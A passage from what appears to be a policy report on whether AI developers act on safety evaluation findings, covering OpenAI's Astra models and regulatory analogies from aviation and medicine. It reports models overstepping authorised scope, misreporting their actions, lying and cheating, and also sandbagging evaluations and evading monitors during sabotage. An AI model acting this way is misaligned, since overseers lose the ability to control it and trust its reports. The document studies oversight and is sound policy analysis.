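Companies had documented an adequate response to only 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings, leaving 86.0 percent without one. The study counted a response only if the company made a specific and proportionate change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and said publicly that it did so because of the finding.

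Suppose a government institute reports that a jailbreak gets Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, to answer dangerous virology questions. The study records a response if Heron's developer fixes the filter and credits the institute. If the developer fixes it within a day but tells nobody, the study records no response, as it would if the developer had ignored the report.

The 86 percent figure is closer to an upper limit on the share of significant-risk findings that companies ignored, because they may have fixed some of those 154 findings without saying so. Even if they had fixed half of them, they would have left 77 alone, or 43 percent of all the significant-risk findings.

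Companies probably often fix problems that evaluations find without announcing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a continuing programme in which the company's staff and outsiders look for jailbreaks, and the company retests new models against the jailbreaks found earlier. But the description is general, so an outside tester couldn't tell from it which finding had led to which change.

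The definition also doesn't account for a company that rejects a finding for good reasons. OpenAI argues that an agent's performance depends on its "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. If an evaluator tested Heron in a harness that no customer uses, the developer might reasonably reply that the result doesn't apply to its product. The study would still count this reply as no response, because the developer changed nothing.

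Some of the coding also depends on judgement, since two careful readers could disagree about whether a new filter is proportionate to a risk. Casper had also already helped write the proposal by Brundage and colleagues for stronger outside audits. But the study concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that outsiders can attribute and verify, and the numbers support that well. No developer appears to have publicly replied to the study or challenged its coding.

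Outside evaluators have little power to demand a better response to their findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that most evaluations happen because a company opted in or paid for them, so the practice relies on the goodwill of a few companies. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, also describes a modest role for outside testing, which is to confirm a developer's claims and supplement its expertise. A company that sees outside findings as expert advice is not obliged to act on them.

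### Tests that delayed or stopped a release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. OpenAI's safety framework rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company also paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

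More testing removed most of the doubt. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

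OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on September 1 and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, after training it to refuse more hacking requests. It refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

The evidence that test results caused these safeguards and limits is strong. OpenAI had written down the threshold and its consequences beforehand, and it announced the worrying result before the remedy.

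The evidence about the delay is weaker because OpenAI had two reasons to slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both Astra's results and the July attack on Hugging Face. The company attributes a two-week pause in some of its training to the attack, which didn't involve Astra. Outsiders also can't measure how long the test results delayed Astra, since OpenAI was still declining to give a launch date on September 1, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

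OpenAI went further with the next version, confirming on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor on two propensity evaluations, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

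There is fairly strong evidence that test results led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, cited specific results as the reason, and the company gave up a model it had wanted to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. But the explanation comes from OpenAI alone. The company had also released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it gave up less by cancelling an update than it would have by cancelling a flagship.

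OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the end of November. It had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's public comparison. This is consistent with OpenAI having fixed the problem, though Gray Swan's test is not one of the two on which GPT-6.1 did badly.

OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. Without that report, the public might not have learned that a test had stopped a release, so the lack of a public announcement doesn't prove that a company failed to act on a finding.

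The Belfer study would not have counted either case, because OpenAI's own staff made both findings. Internal testers have some advantages in getting a developer to act on a result. They can test a model months before launch, and they work for the people who decide on the release. An outside evaluator who gets Heron nine days before launch may deliver a finding after the developer has scheduled the announcement.

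### A release that went ahead

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its tests showed that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes get past the monitors while carrying out sabotage.

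OpenAI gives two main reasons for going ahead with Astra. Astra evaded monitoring mainly when testers told it to, and other tests suggested that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misbehave in the first place. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI also added automatic monitoring that runs whenever customers use Astra with tools.

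The monitoring is a real safeguard, but it partly depends on the written reasoning that the tests had just shown to be less reliable. Fewer flags could also mean that the model hides its misbehaviour better. OpenAI has better evidence from a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, of whether models go after forbidden targets instead of doing their task. Sol did so in 56 percent of trials without its usual safeguards. Astra never did, but it may have recognised the test. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

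OpenAI clearly knew about the adverse result, since it published the result with the model. It is much less clear whether the company made the wrong decision. In its published reasoning, OpenAI does not explain how far monitorability would have to fall before it held a model back. A threshold like the one for hacking would have made the decision easier to judge.

### Government action

Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in the Belfer study, or 19 percent, and took binding action on one. Taking up a finding can mean only quoting it, as when Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted AISI's warning to British MPs without committing his government to a law.

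These figures probably understate the influence of evaluations on policy. Legislators often respond to many pieces of evidence at once, so a law like California's SB 53 can owe a lot to years of test results without citing any of them. Governments also have no reason to act separately on every jailbreak if the developer can fix it.

When governments do intervene, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a test was the reason. OpenAI said it was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, which is strong evidence that officials caused the delay. But the government published neither a test result nor the standard it had applied, so there is only weak evidence that an evaluation finding was the reason.

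### From a finding to a repair in aviation and medicine

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 similar aircraft for inspection. On January 24, it approved an inspection procedure that each plane had to pass before flying again. The FAA also refused to let Boeing increase 737 MAX production until it was satisfied with the company's quality control.

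A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigated the cause. It found that four bolts were missing, traced the error to Boeing's factory, and recommended changes to both Boeing and the FAA. The board can't ground a plane or fine anyone, and in this respect it resembles Britain's AI Security Institute. But federal law requires the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, to answer each recommendation within 90 days. The department must say whether it will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and explain any refusal. The board then rates the answer and tracks what the department does.

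Requiring developers to answer each serious finding in writing would fix the main weakness in the Belfer study's evidence. If Heron's developer had to accept or reject each one, outsiders could tell whether it had quietly fixed the problem, refused for stated reasons, or never read the finding.

Medicines regulators put more of the burden of proof on the company. A manufacturer can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts its evidence. If the evidence falls short, the FDA sends a letter listing the problems, and the manufacturer normally has a year to resubmit before the FDA can treat the application as withdrawn. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* criticises AI evaluation as "a complete reversal of the burden of proof", because companies may proceed until a third party shows that a particular model is dangerous.

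That criticism applies more to the voluntary systems in the United States and Britain than to the EU, where developers must justify the risk before release but don't need the regulator's approval.

| Step | Aircraft in the US | New medicines in the US | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to respond | The Transportation Department must accept or refuse each recommendation | The manufacturer must fix the problems or lose the application | EU developers must answer the AI Office, but not outside evaluators |
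| Deadline | 90 days | Normally one year | The AI Office sets deadlines for its own questions |
| Recheck | The board follows up; airlines inspect the planes under FAA rules | The FDA reviews the new evidence | The AI Office can test models but has announced no tests; Chinese officials may question a chatbot before launch |
| Power to stop | The FAA can ground aircraft | The FDA can refuse approval | The EU and China have one; the US has used export controls; SB 53 and British law provide none |

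The EU has the powers to complete every step, but an outside evaluator's finding does not automatically trigger the use of any of them. Britain has no power to halt a deployment, as the Commons committee noted. Even when a finding comes from a government institute, acting on it depends on the developer's cooperation.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. That body can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, and a government agency supervises it. An AI version without similar powers would add more tests when it is already difficult to get companies to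 act on the results of existing ones.

### Where the comparison fails

A repair to an AI model is harder to verify than a bolt that an inspector can see is in place. Heron's developer could train the model to refuse only the exact questions an evaluator had used, so a useful recheck would need new questions.

The deadlines would also have to be much shorter. OpenAI planned to replace GPT-6 Astra after about a month, so a 90-day deadline could expire after most customers had moved to another model. For open-weight models, even a fast response may come too late.

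Outside findings about AI vary more in quality than the safety board's recommendations do. The board has legal powers to collect evidence and may spend more than a year on an investigation, while an academic may have tested Heron for a weekend through its public website. A duty to answer every paper would waste a lot of time, especially at small companies. A duty that at first covered only serious findings from government institutes and accredited evaluators would make more sense.

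A drug regulator can also rely on clinical trials, whose methods researchers have refined over decades. There is no agreed test for loss of control, so an agency that had to approve every AI model might block a safe one or endorse a dangerous one. This is a good reason not to copy the FDA's approval system now, but a regulator could still require developers to respond to findings, because a developer that thinks a test is wrong could explain why in its response.

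A ban on sales would not have stopped the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Medicines law deals with risks before release better than most AI law does. The FDA can halt a clinical trial years before a drug reaches the market, because the trial itself can hurt people.
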